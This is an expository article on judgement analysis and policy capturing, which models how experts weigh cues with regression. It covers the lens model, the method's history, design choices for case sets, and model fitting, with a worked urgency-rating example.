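# Judgement analysis and policy capturing for decision support

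## What policy capturing is and where it came from

Policy capturing, also called judgement analysis, uses a person's judgements to work out how that person weighs evidence. An analyst collects judgements on many cases, notes what the person knew about each case, and fits a statistical model that predicts the judgements from that information. Psychologists developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers have since used it to study doctors, bail judges, weather forecasters and highway engineers, among others.

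*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) describes two rheumatologists who worked in the same department and shared the care of their patients. Each rated the severity of disease in 50 "paper patients", written case descriptions that varied in five items: a score for the state of the joints, the patient's capacity to function, pain, morning stiffness, and the patient's own overall assessment. The analysts then used regression to find the weighted sum of the five items that came closest to each doctor's ratings. The patient's own assessment counted heavily in one doctor's ratings and for nothing in the other's. The two doctors held quite similar beliefs about how they worked, so they could have talked at length without finding out why they disagreed about certain patients.

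A few terms recur throughout this literature. The *judge* is the person whose judgements the analyst models, usually an expert and only occasionally someone who sits in a court. A *cue* is one piece of information the judge can use, such as the pain score. The *criterion* is the true state or outcome that the judgement is about, where anyone can know it. A judge's *policy* is the regular way in which he or she turns cues into judgements, and the *weight* of a cue is its influence on them. In the simplest model, which Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, sets out, the policy is a sum:

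J′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

J′ is the predicted judgement, each X is the value of a cue, each b is that cue's weight, and a is a constant. If the weight for pain is 4, one more point of pain raises the predicted severity rating by four points, with the other cues unchanged. The regression finds the constant and weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual judgements. The expert's judgement is on the left of the equation, where an economist would normally put the real outcome, so nothing in the calculation depends on how ill the patient actually was. A close fit means that the analyst can predict the doctor's judgements, even if those judgements are wrong.

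### The lens model

Much of this research starts from a diagram that Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, drew to explain how people cope with an uncertain world. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the idea to a sketch in the notebooks of his colleague Fritz Heider. The diagram has the criterion on the left, a column of cues in the middle and the judgement on the right. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and then converge on the judgement, much as a lens brings rays of light to a point. In weather forecasting, for example, the criterion might be tomorrow's temperature. The forecaster cannot observe it, so she bases her judgement on cues such as today's readings, each of which is a fallible sign of what is coming.

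The lines on the left show how closely each cue is related to the truth, or criterion, and the lines on the right show how closely it is related to the judgement. The cues also overlap, so one can often substitute for another. Brunswik thought this essential to how people cope when no single cue is reliable. Clinicians have to cope in the same way, because two patients with the same disorder may show different symptoms. The arc joining the two ends of the picture represents *achievement*, the correlation between judgements and criterion, where 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

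An analyst can model each side of the lens separately. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes actuarial models, which regress the criterion on the cues, from models that regress the judge's predictions on the same cues. Comparing the two sets of weights shows where a judge relies on a cue more than its relationship to the criterion warrants. The lens model equation links both models to achievement.

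An analyst can answer many questions using only the cues and the judge's responses, such as which cues influence the judge, whether two colleagues weigh them alike, and whether the model can forecast the next judgement. The analyst also needs a criterion, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome, to find out whether the judge is accurate, whether a cue merits its weight, or whether the model would be more accurate than the judge. Often no criterion is available. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, give the usual reasons, which they take from Ray Cooksey's handbook *Judgement Analysis* (1996). The question may have no ascertainable right answer, law or ethics may prevent researchers from obtaining the outcome, the outcome may arrive after the study has ended, or the cases may be hypothetical. In one study they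 describe, 81 British judges made bail decisions on 41 hypothetical defendants. The researchers could model each judge's policy, but they had no outcomes to check the decisions against because the defendants were not real. Some researchers use the judgements of other experts as the criterion. That can be useful, but it tests whether the judge agrees with a panel rather than whether the judge is right.

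### From corn judges to clinicians

The earliest known example is an analysis of how corn judges think, published in 1923 by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States. Wallace had doubted the accepted ways of choosing seed corn since he was a student at Iowa State, when, according to *Henry Wallace and statistics*, he began experiments on the family farm to test them. According to Armstrong, his analysis relied on work that a researcher named Hughes had reported in 1917. Experts of the day rated corn in spring to predict the size of the crop, and Hughes had them rate 500 ears. They agreed substantially with one another. A model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts were putting too much weight on the length of the ear.

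Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, compared the visible traits of seed ears with the yields. They found that several traits, including length, weight and the number of rows of kernels, correlated too weakly with yield to be of any value in judging seed corn. So the experts agreed with each other and followed a policy that an analyst could write down, but that policy predicted yield poorly. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own predictions were, which leaves open whether his model did better or worse than they did.

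The modern work begins with Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, who in 1955 took the lens model from the study of perception and applied it to clinical psychologists. He argued that a clinician was "an instrument to be understood in terms of a probability model". In his study, which Dhami and Mumpower recount in detail, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Each patient's score on a standard IQ test served as the criterion. The median correlation between estimates and scores was 0.47.

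Hammond then fitted a regression to each side of the lens, with the four most valid Rorschach cues as predictors. The best weighted sum of the four correlated only 0.479 with the IQ scores. The clinicians were therefore doing about as well as those cues allowed, and most of their error arose because the inkblots were weak evidence. When they could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median correlation rose to 0.64. Individual clinicians still differed, and some used cues that had no value while others neglected good ones.

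As a further test, Hammond built a model of each clinician from 39 of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so the models predicted the clinicians far better than the clinicians predicted IQ. Hammond's paper also drew on a study with no criterion, in which clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. He compared the regression model of a medic with that of a psychologist to see how far the two agreed.

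### Two names

Psychologists at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas arrived at the same calculation while working on a personnel problem. In 1995 Thomas Stewart, who works in Hammond's tradition, asked some of them how the names had arisen. The Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* records their answers. The Air Force wanted to assign people to jobs so as to get the greatest total value. Mathematicians had a way to solve this kind of problem, but nobody could say how much a given person in a given job was worth. Joe Ward and his colleagues replied that, in that case, the Air Force could dismiss the counsellors who were trying to put people in the right jobs and assign everyone at random. Since the counsellors were probably achieving something, the group proposed to "capture" their policy with regression models and use the predicted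 values in place of the missing ones.

Both terms came out of informal talk in that group and reached print in the early 1960s. James Naylor, who did contract work for the base, always distinguished between them. To him, judgement analysis, or JAN, was a technique for grouping judges with similar policies, and capturing each judge's policy was its first stage. Stewart disliked the term "policy capturing", and said his dislike peaked at a meeting where a colleague drew a stick figure chasing a "policy" with a butterfly net. By 1998 he wanted to keep "judgment analysis" for studies that model both sides of the lens with familiar tasks and realistic cases, and to use "policy capturing" for plain regression on judgements. Cooksey agreed, but admitted that he had called a chapter of his own book "Capturing Judgment Policies". Other researchers have not kept to Stewart's distinction either; Dhami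 and Mumpower report that they use both names for modelling judgements without a criterion.

### What a matching model leaves open

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) uses neither "judgement analysis" nor "policy capturing", but it gave the field its most useful warning, that a regression model can reproduce a person's judgements without necessarily describing the thinking behind them. Hoffman, at the Oregon Research Institute, called such a model *paramorphic*, a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Hoffman thought a regression model of a judge resembled the formula because it is correct at its own level and good for prediction, but leaves the underlying structure undetermined.

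Suppose that two doctors score severity from pain and stiffness, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a patient has 6 for pain and 3 for stiffness:

- Doctor A adds pain to stiffness: 6 + 3 = 9.
- Doctor B finds the worse symptom, starts from its score, and moves up by the milder one: 6 + 3 = 9.

Doctor B always compares the symptoms and Doctor A never does, but their totals agree for every possible patient. A regression therefore gives each cue a weight of 1 for both doctors, and collecting more cases cannot distinguish the two. Hoffman illustrated this algebraically with a judge who computes X + Y and another who computes √(X² + Y² + 2XY), who give the same answer whenever X + Y is not negative.

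Even rules that produce different judgements can be hard to distinguish. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, reports an experiment in which the judge was a computer, so the researchers knew exactly how it reached its decisions. They programmed it with eleven rules for rating applicants on three cues, such as a test score, a grade average and an interview rating. One rule multiplied the cues together, yet a weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.88 with the results. Rules that took the cues one at a time and stopped at the first clear signal were harder to imitate. For most of the other rules, an analyst who did not know the program would have concluded that the judge was adding the cues. Hammond himself went too far in 1964, when he and his colleagues described clinicians' inferences as nearly identical with multiple regression. In 1996 he listed his overemphasis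 on the technique among his sins.

An obvious shortcut is to ask experts what weights they use. Hoffman tried this by having judges spread 100 points over the cues. Two people had each judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine items of information. One gave points that matched the regression weights well. The other's points were further off, although a weighted sum fitted that judge's ratings better (a correlation of 0.948, against 0.829 for the first judge). Kirwan and colleagues report a wider gap among rheumatologists. On a new set of patients, models built from earlier judgements accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the doctors' ratings, while the policies the doctors themselves described accounted for 34 per cent. Given Hoffman's warning, this better prediction does not mean that the models describe what the doctors were thinking. Ward later devised a compromise, "policy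 specifying", in which the judge builds a model, looks at its output and adjusts it until the output seems right.

Policy capturing also differs from asking experts for probabilities. A doctor who puts the chance of a disease at 70 per cent is making a claim about the patient, and a series of such claims can be checked against what the patients turned out to have. Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic, in *Cue Utilization in a Numerical Prediction Task*, note that researchers on judgement have used two ideal models. The Bayesian model is based on probabilities and the rule for revising them in the light of evidence, and the regression model is based on correlations. Policy capturing follows the regression approach. The judge may answer on any scale, including probability, because the analyst studies how the answers relate to the cues. A single answer of 70 per cent does not show which findings led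 to it, but an analyst could apply policy capturing to a hundred such answers if each were recorded with the findings.

### Understanding, replacing and assisting the judge

The least demanding use of a captured policy is to understand how someone makes judgements, since this requires no criterion. The two rheumatologists could use their models to discuss how much a patient's own opinion ought to count. With a criterion, people can also use a model to find a specific mistake, such as the corn experts' reliance on long ears.

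An analyst can also use the model in place of the judge, a practice Robyn Dawes named bootstrapping. It can improve on the judge because a formula applies the policy the same way every time, while a person is inconsistent. Goldberg's *Man vs Model of Man* (1970) reports that, on one diagnostic task, models of clinicians were generally more valid than the clinicians themselves, even on cases not used to build the models. However, consistency helps only if the policy is sound, because a model of a corn judge who gives too much weight to long ears will do the same.

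Alternatively, the judge can keep the decision and receive the model's prediction as advice. Kirwan and colleagues describe an early version in a rheumatology clinic, where three doctors could see the assessment that each doctor's model predicted for each patient. Researchers still study both model assistance and bootstrapping, and *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines them together. Advice from a model of one's own judgement is unusual because it adds no knowledge of the cues beyond what the judge already applied. When the judge's decision differs from the prediction, the judge may have made a mistake or may have noticed something about the case that the cues did not include.

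## Choosing the judgement, the cues and the cases

A regression can estimate weights only for the cues the analyst recorded, and only over the values the cases cover. Much of what a captured policy can show therefore depends on choices the analyst makes before anyone judges a case.

### The judgement and its scale

The analyst first decides which judgement to model. "How severe is this patient's arthritis?" and "Would you start this patient on a new drug?" are similar questions, but a doctor can think the disease is severe and still not start the drug because the patient is pregnant. If the model will advise on prescribing, the analyst should build it from prescribing decisions.

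The answer scale needs the same care. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies and found that most used a continuous rating scale, sometimes for a yes-or-no choice. In one study, physicians rated how likely they were to prescribe a lipid-lowering drug, although in practice they either prescribe it or do not. Ratings suit linear regression and provide more information per case, since a doctor who would prescribe the drug to two patients may rate one at 55 and the other at 95. But the analyst then has to guess the rating at which the doctor would prescribe.

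Asking judges for both an estimate and a decision takes little extra effort, and it means the analyst does not have to guess one from the other. In a study described by Kirwan and colleagues, 56 rheumatologists compared measurements on 50 paper patients before and after a year of treatment, then estimated how much each patient had changed and said whether the change was clinically significant. Where a criterion exists, Cooksey recommends collecting judgements in the criterion's own units, so that judges do not have to convert familiar units into ones made up for the study.

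### Finding the cues

Next the analyst has to find out what information experts use, usually by interviewing them, watching them work and reading the files of past cases. Each source has gaps. An expert in an interview may forget to mention information they use automatically, an observer can see which page of a file a doctor opens but not whether it affected the judgement, and a file contains only what someone recorded. Relying on one expert's list is also risky. When Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce surveyed a fifth of British rheumatologists for *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* (1983), opinions differed widely on the importance of every clinical measure.

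This groundwork should also establish how often each value of a cue occurs and which cues tend to go together. Dhami and colleagues present a 1987 study by Hammond and others as a model. In that study, 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways. Safety experts named ten essential cues, such as lane width. The researchers took the values of eight cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes of the roads, so the engineers judged combinations of features found on real roads. Few studies are this thorough. Of 42 studies in Brunswik's tradition that used invented cases, eight did no such groundwork, and the others often reported little about how the cues were distributed or correlated.

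If the analyst misses a cue, the weights of the remaining cues can be wrong. Suppose a doctor adds one point of severity for each point of pain and two for each point of joint swelling, but the analyst has recorded only pain. If each extra point of pain comes with half a point more swelling on average, the regression will give pain a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Half of that weight comes from swelling, but the analyst cannot tell this from the output. The model will predict the doctor's judgements well as long as pain and swelling rise together, but badly for a patient who has one without the other.

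Invented cases avoid this error because the doctor sees only what is on the page. However, Dhami and colleagues warn that an experienced judge may notice that something relevant is missing and be unable to judge in the usual way. Novices are less likely to notice, but they have no developed policy to capture.

Every added cue requires more cases, and Stewart advised in 1988 that analysts keep the number of cues as small as possible. In a pilot, the analyst can give a few experts some draft cases, ask what else they wanted to know, and add a cue only when several of them ask for it.

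The analyst must also choose the values that each cue takes. If every patient has a pain score between 4 and 6, a doctor who cares a lot about pain will show little sign of it. Two values per cue are enough to estimate a straight line but cannot reveal a curve, as when a doctor ignores pain until it passes 7. Cooksey and others advise showing cues in their original units, for example age in years instead of "young" or "old". An analyst who writes "high blood pressure" on the page has already made part of the judgement. Even so, in about two-thirds of the Brunswikian studies with invented cases, judges saw cues that the researcher had already interpreted.

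### Factorial and representative designs

The analyst then combines the cues into cases. In a *factorial design*, every combination of cue values appears equally often, so three levels of pain and three of stiffness make nine patients. The cues are then uncorrelated, which makes their effects much easier to separate. If two cues have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated cues. At a correlation of 0.9, the analyst would need roughly five times as many cases to estimate the weights as precisely.

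The drawback of a factorial design is that some of its combinations cannot occur, and others are very rare but appear as often as the common ones. Brunswik compared an experiment of this sort to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". For example, if an analyst studying how air-defence operators judge threats crosses aircraft type with speed, one case may be a helicopter flying at twice the speed of sound. Operators have no experience of such a case, and might ignore the speed, assume that the identification is wrong, or just put down a number. The regression gives that number the same influence as any other.

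His deeper objection was that judges can sensibly substitute one cue for another only when the two are correlated, so an experimenter who removes the correlations may alter the process the experiment was meant to study.

Brunswik's alternative was *representative design*, in which the researcher samples cases from the setting where the judge normally works. Hammond later allowed invented cases too, if their cues had the same ranges, frequencies and correlations as in the real setting. The judge then sees the kind of case that the model will later predict. The drawbacks are that the weights are less certain and that ordinary cases may not distinguish between rival accounts of how the judge thinks.

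An experiment by Rieskamp and Hoffrage, described by Dhami and colleagues, shows how large this trade-off can be. Participants saw groups of four companies, described by six cues such as share capital, and picked the one they thought had the highest profit. The researchers wanted to know which of eight strategies people were using. They first drew 30 groups at random from 70 real companies. On these groups, any two strategies made the same prediction 92 per cent of the time on average, and every strategy correctly predicted between 79 and 83 per cent of the choices, so the results could not show which one people used. The researchers then selected 30 groups on which the strategies disagreed more. Success rates ranged from 33 to 66 per cent, which separated the strategies, but the average fell from 81 to 51 per cent. Using only the second set would have led the researchers to badly underestimate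 how well these strategies predict choices among ordinary companies.

Representative cases are therefore better for a system that has to predict an expert's next decision, while selected or factorial cases are better for working out which cues or rules the expert uses. Researchers mostly use factorial designs whatever their purpose. Among studies with invented cases, 79 per cent of those in Brunswik's tradition used them, compared with 77 per cent of the others. An analyst can remove impossible cases, such as supersonic helicopters, from a factorial set. This reintroduces a small correlation between the cues, which is usually worth accepting. None of the Brunswikian factorial studies removed such cases, and only two of the other factorial studies did.

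### How many cases

The usual rule of thumb, which Cooksey's handbook also gives, is at least five cases per cue and preferably ten. With fewer cases, a regression fits more of the chance variation in the ratings. If a judge chose ratings at random, a regression with k cues and n cases would still account, on average, for k/(n − 1) of their variation. With five cues, that is 21 per cent for 25 cases and 10 per cent for 50. The rule is only rough, since an analyst needs more cases when the judge is erratic or the cues are strongly correlated. In the review by Dhami and colleagues, the typical study of invented cases used about 50 cases, enough by this rule for five to ten cues.

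Full factorial designs soon become too large to administer. Five cues with three levels each make 243 cases, and sixteen cues with five levels each make more than 150 billion. Analysts therefore use a *fractional factorial design*, a subset of the full set chosen so that the cues stay uncorrelated or nearly so. In a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, livestock experts rated 64 written descriptions of pigs that varied in eleven cues. With only two levels per cue, the full set would have had 2,048 descriptions.

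A fraction saves cases by giving up the ability to tell certain effects apart. Take three cues, each either high (+1) or low (−1), and keep only these four of the eight possible patients:

| Pain | Stiffness | Swelling |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

No two columns are correlated, so the analyst can estimate a weight for each cue. But swelling always equals pain multiplied by stiffness. A doctor who ignores swelling and gives higher ratings whenever pain and stiffness match will therefore produce the same ratings as a doctor who looks only at swelling. The design is safe if the analyst has good grounds for thinking such combined effects are small. Larger fractions can keep the more plausible combined effects separate from the effects of single cues.

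Fatigue also limits the number of cases. A tired judge may fall back on one or two cues, and the captured policy then reflects a shortcut for finishing the questionnaire. Fifty or sixty cases seem tolerable, since Kirwan and colleagues mention busy general practitioners who did not find that many particularly arduous. Putting the cases in a different random order for each judge keeps tiredness from always affecting the same ones. Some researchers divide a large set of cases among many people. In a study of shopping centres, 214 members of the public each rated 16 invented centres out of 128. This gives a model of the group's average policy, but 16 ratings are far too few to model any one person on ten cues, so the method is of little use for assisting a particular expert.

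The analyst should show some cases twice, spaced well apart and without telling the judge, because inconsistent answers to the same case limit how well any model can predict the judge's answers. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 patients, described on paper, twice a year apart, with some duplicates in each session. Judgements of the duplicates correlated 0.76, and judgements made a year apart correlated 0.70. A 2002 review by Karren and Barringer found that few policy-capturing papers had analysed the reliability of their judges, as cited in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues, 2022).

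### Invented cases, past records and live decisions

Invented cases let the analyst control the correlations between cues, repeat cases and give every judge the same material. They also separate judgement from observation. Two doctors who examine the same swollen knee may see different things, but an invented case can give them both the same joint score of 14. A model built from such cases therefore does not measure how well a doctor examines knees.

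Past records have the advantage of covering real decisions that had consequences, and they may also include the outcome. However, a file leaves out much of what the judge knew, such as how the patient walked into the room or that the ward had no free beds, so missing cues are a bigger danger than with invented cases. People also sometimes write up a case after deciding it and mention mainly the findings that support the decision. An analyst who fits a model to those notes will overestimate how closely the decision followed from the evidence.

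Selection is harder to spot. If the analyst uses only patients over 60, the model may not apply to younger ones, but the weights for the older patients can still be right. The problem is worse when the decision itself determines which cases enter the sample, because those weights can then be wrong too. Suppose a hospital keeps full files only on patients whom the doctor chose to treat. The files will include patients with mild pain only if something else persuaded the doctor to treat them, perhaps a bad blood test or an unrecorded worry. Every patient in the files was treated, whether their pain was mild or severe, so pain seems to matter less than it did to the doctor, however many such files the analyst collects.

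Analysts can also collect decisions as experts make them. In *Judging disease activity in clinical practice in rheumatoid arthritis* (1990), six rheumatologists followed 113 patients with early disease for up to three years. If a doctor started a slow-acting drug, the researchers inferred that the doctor judged the disease to be highly active. They inferred a judgement of low activity from signs such as a drug left unchanged for at least a year or treatment stopped because of remission. This approach uses decisions that affect real patients instead of ratings of imaginary ones. But it tends to lose the doubtful cases, where a doctor might most want a second opinion. For example, a drug left unchanged for eight months fits neither description. The same decision can also have other causes, such as side effects or a patient who dislikes tablets.

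Records and live decisions take time to build up, and the judge's policy may change during that time. Kirwan and colleagues mention a trainee in general practice whose policy shifted over six months until it was close to her trainer's. A model fitted to all her decisions from that period would average her old and new policies, and might describe a policy she never followed.

### Do people judge paper cases as they judge real ones?

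The most direct test has the same judge rate the same cases in both forms, real and on paper. Rheumatologists rated patients in their clinics, and some weeks later rated paper patients made from the same observations. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I* reports a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of ratings, which is high given that a rheumatologist's repeated ratings of the same case are not perfectly consistent. However, a correlation does not detect a uniform shift. It would still be 1 if a doctor rated every paper patient ten points higher than the real one.

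Kirwan and colleagues describe the agreement for middle-ear infection as reasonable but lower. In a study of 98 family practitioners' test ordering, a model's predictions correlated 0.74 with the choices the doctors made in practice. This figure can't be fairly compared with the 0.90 because it includes the model's errors as well as any effect of using paper cases. Still, a difference between specialties makes sense. Rheumatologists are used to numerical data and to hospital summaries that look much like paper patients, while a general practitioner diagnoses an ear infection by examining the ear.

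Ratings can also agree fairly well while the weights behind them differ. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured from representative and unrepresentative cases, six of which appear below.

| Judges and task | Invented cases | More realistic cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livestock experts rating pigs | 64 written descriptions | Photographs of 8 pigs | 9 to 11 significant cues on paper, fewer than 3 with photographs |
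| San Diego judges setting bail | 8 cases for each of 18 judges | 105 cases decided by 5 of the judges | 3 significant cues on paper, 1 in court |
| Arbitrators deciding pay disputes | 32 police disputes | 208 real teacher disputes | Same order of weights for the cues that could be compared |
| General practitioners assessing mental health problems | 50 written cases | 90 videotaped consultations | No significant difference in weights |
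| Members of the public rating shopping centres | 16 invented centres each | 29 existing centres | 4 significant cues for invented centres, 10 for real ones; equally good predictions |
| Students rating cars they might buy | 18 cars with uncorrelated cues | The same cars with plausible correlations | Two weights differed; equally good predictions |

Counting significant cues is a poor way to show that people use more cues on paper than in life, which weakens the evidence from the pig and bail studies. With ratings of only eight photographed pigs, an analyst could hardly have found more than a few significant cues, however many the experts were using. Real pigs also have correlated features, which makes it harder for any one cue to reach significance. The shopping-centre study found the opposite pattern to the pig and bail studies. Comparisons of weights or predictions are more informative,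 and those in the table are fairly reassuring. The arbitrators' weights kept their order, and where the car buyers' weights changed, the predictions were no worse. On this evidence, paper cases are a reasonable substitute when experts normally receive their information as scores and written findings, but there is less reason to trust them when experts work from sights and sounds.

### Which cues judges look at

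An analyst who puts sixteen cues on a page usually assumes that the judge reads all of them. Pizzo and colleagues checked this with an eye-tracker, in what they describe as the first study to combine eye-tracking with policy capturing. Twenty-six science students and 18 professionals from science companies rated 30 possible research collaborations with university academics on how attractive each was and how likely they were to explore it further. Sixteen cues described each collaboration, including the partner's financial commitment and the number of rival partners. Each cue had its own line, with a written label and a mark on a five-point scale from low to high. The labels stayed in the same place and only the marks changed between collaborations.

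In the first case, participants missed about two of the sixteen labels on average. By the last cases they were skipping about seven and spending much less time reading. They may still have been using those cues, since people who remember that the fourth line is about money don't need to read its label again. The marks are better evidence of which cues participants used, because only the marks changed from case to case. Participants missed about six of the sixteen marks in the first case and about eight by the end. Even allowing for some eye-tracker error, they probably never saw a good part of the information on the page.

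Participants skipped fewer of the cues that had significant weights in their own models, and fewer of those they later ranked as important. However, with 30 cases for 16 cues, the models were unreliable. By the formula above, random ratings would have produced a fit of 16/29, or 55 per cent. The lines were also in a fixed order, and participants reached the top half of the page sooner than the bottom half, so the researchers could not fully separate a cue's importance from its position. Varying the order between judges, while keeping it the same for each judge, would largely solve this without making anyone search the page again for every case.

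Students and professionals approached the task in much the same way, although the professionals averaged eleven years of work experience and the students fewer than two. Pizzo and colleagues caution that the two groups may still have given different ratings and weighed the cues differently, so an analyst who wants to capture an expert's policy still needs to study an expert.

### Signs of a bad design

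Some faults in the case set can be found before anyone judges it. A table of correlations between the cues will show which pairs are so closely correlated that no regression could separate their effects. It will also show whether cues that people in the field know go together are uncorrelated in the set, in which case someone should read through it for impossible cases. If a cue hardly varies across the cases, a low weight for it does not show that the judge considers it unimportant.

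A pilot reveals other faults. If most ratings bunch at one end of the scale, the cases are too alike or too easy. If judges give the same case very different ratings on different days, they may be guessing at information missing from the page, and the analyst should ask them what it is.

Judges' complaints also deserve attention, but their timing matters. In Kirwan and colleagues' account, one general practitioner dismissed the methods as "totally artificial and invalid", and doctors generally found the paper patients with ear infections not very lifelike. An analyst who hears this during a pilot should change the cases. But one centre that had asked to join the research wanted to dissociate itself only after the results showed considerable differences in how its doctors diagnosed and prescribed. An objection raised at that point may have little to do with the design.

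## Fitting the model and reading the weights

Once the expert has judged the cases, the analyst can fit the regression to a table in which each row holds a case's cue values and the expert's answer.

### The equation for one judge

Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, writes a judge's policy as the weighted sum introduced earlier, with an extra term for what the sum misses:

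Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Y is now the judgement the expert gave, and k is the number of cues. The constant b₀ is the prediction when every cue equals zero. Such a case may not exist; for example, no patient has a blood pressure of zero. The last term, e, is the *residual*, the expert's judgement minus the model's prediction for that case.

The usual measure of fit is R_s, the correlation between the predicted and the actual judgements. Its square is the share of the variance in the judgements that the weighted sum accounts for. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 judgement tasks and found a mean R_s of 0.80. For a judge with an R_s of 0.80, the weighted sum accounts for 64 per cent of the variance and the residuals for the other 36 per cent.

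R_s only partly measures a judge's consistency. Many researchers call it consistency, and *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) accordingly treats the residual share as a measure of inconsistency. But a doctor who always gives the same answer to the same case will still have residuals if she ignores pain until the pain score passes 7, or if she uses something the analyst left out of the model.

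Repeated cases help to separate the two. If a judge's repeated ratings correlate 0.836, chance variation limits any model's correlation with the ratings to about √0.836, or 0.914. One of Hoffman's two judges of intelligence had that reliability, and a weighted sum correlated 0.829 with the judge's ratings. Dividing 0.829 by 0.914 gives 0.907, whose square is 0.823, so the weighted sum left nearly 18 per cent of the repeatable variance unexplained. The other judge had a reliability of 0.876, which gives a ceiling of 0.936. The weighted sum reached 0.948 for that judge, leaving no repeatable variance for a more complicated model to explain. It could slightly exceed the ceiling because both figures are estimates.

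Residuals may also depend on the order of the cases. Beckstead notes in *Modeling sequential context effects in judgment analysis* that in perception experiments, people's ratings often shift towards or away from the previous item. A doctor's ratings might shift in the same way after she has rated a very sick patient, and plotting the residuals in the order she saw the cases would show this.

### A worked example

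Suppose a doctor rates the urgency of eight patients from 0 to 100. The cues are abnormal blood pressure (A), severe pain (B) and age over 70 (C), each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent.

| A | B | C | Rating | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 20 | 18 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
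| +1 | −1 | +1 | 56 | 58 | −2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 72 | 70 | +2 |

Every combination appears once, so the cues are uncorrelated and the analyst can find the weights by hand. The ratings add up to 320, which gives a mean of 40, and that is the constant. The four patients with abnormal blood pressure have an average rating of 60 and the other four an average of 20. Going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units, so the weight is half the difference:

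- Blood pressure: (60 − 20)/2 = 20
- Pain: (46 − 34)/2 = 6
- Age: (44 − 36)/2 = 4

The model is therefore 40 + 20A + 6B + 4C. It gives 40 − 20 − 6 + 4 = 18 for the second patient, who is over 70 and has neither of the other signs. The doctor gave 20, so the residual is 2.

The analyst calculates R² by comparing the residuals with the total variation. The squared distances of the ratings from their mean are 900, 400, 324, 144, 100, 256, 484 and 1,024, which sum to 3,632. Four residuals are zero and four are 2 or −2, so their squares sum to 16. R² is 1 − 16/3,632 = 0.996, and R_s is 0.998.

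All four misses are for patients over 70. For these patients, the doctor's ratings were two points above the prediction when blood pressure and pain were both present or both absent, and two points below it when only one was present. She may have a special rule for older patients, or the differences may be accidental. Adding a term for every combination of cues would give the model eight coefficients for eight ratings, so it would fit perfectly whatever ratings the doctor gave.

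### Why eight cases are too few

Beckstead sets out what determines the standard error of a weight, which measures how much the weight would vary from one set of judgements to another. With m cases and k cues, it is

SE = (s_Y / s_X) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − R²_X)(m − k − 1))]

Here s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of the judgements and of the cue, and R²_X is how well the other cues predict this one. In the example R²_X is zero and the standard error of each weight is only 0.7, because the invented doctor is far more consistent than real ones. If her ratings typically strayed ten points from the weighted sum, the standard error would be 3.5, and a 95 per cent confidence interval around the weight of 4 for age would run from about −6 to 14, so the analyst could not tell whether age raised or lowered her ratings. With 80 such cases the interval would be about 2 to 6.

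A single mistaken rating can also change the weights a lot when the set is small. If the doctor had written 88 for the last patient when she meant 72, all three weights would have risen by two points, and the weight for age would have gone up by half. A high R² doesn't mean the weights are reliable, since by the formula given earlier even random ratings would produce an average R² of 3/7, or 43 per cent.

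Judges in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected made 88 judgements on average. In one of the medical studies listed in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, nine nuclear medicine physicians each made 280 judgements based on five cues. In another, general practitioners each made only 20 judgements based on eight cues.

Small studies are especially unreliable for deciding which cues an expert uses. Researchers often count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant, a practice Beckstead calls dubious. In his example from Cooksey's handbook, with 30 cases and six cues, one weight was 0.267 with a standard error of 0.146 and was not significant at the 5 per cent level. If 0.267 were the true weight, a study of that size would fail to find it significant 58 per cent of the time. The confidence interval, from about −0.03 to 0.57, shows the uncertainty more directly,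 because it includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate.

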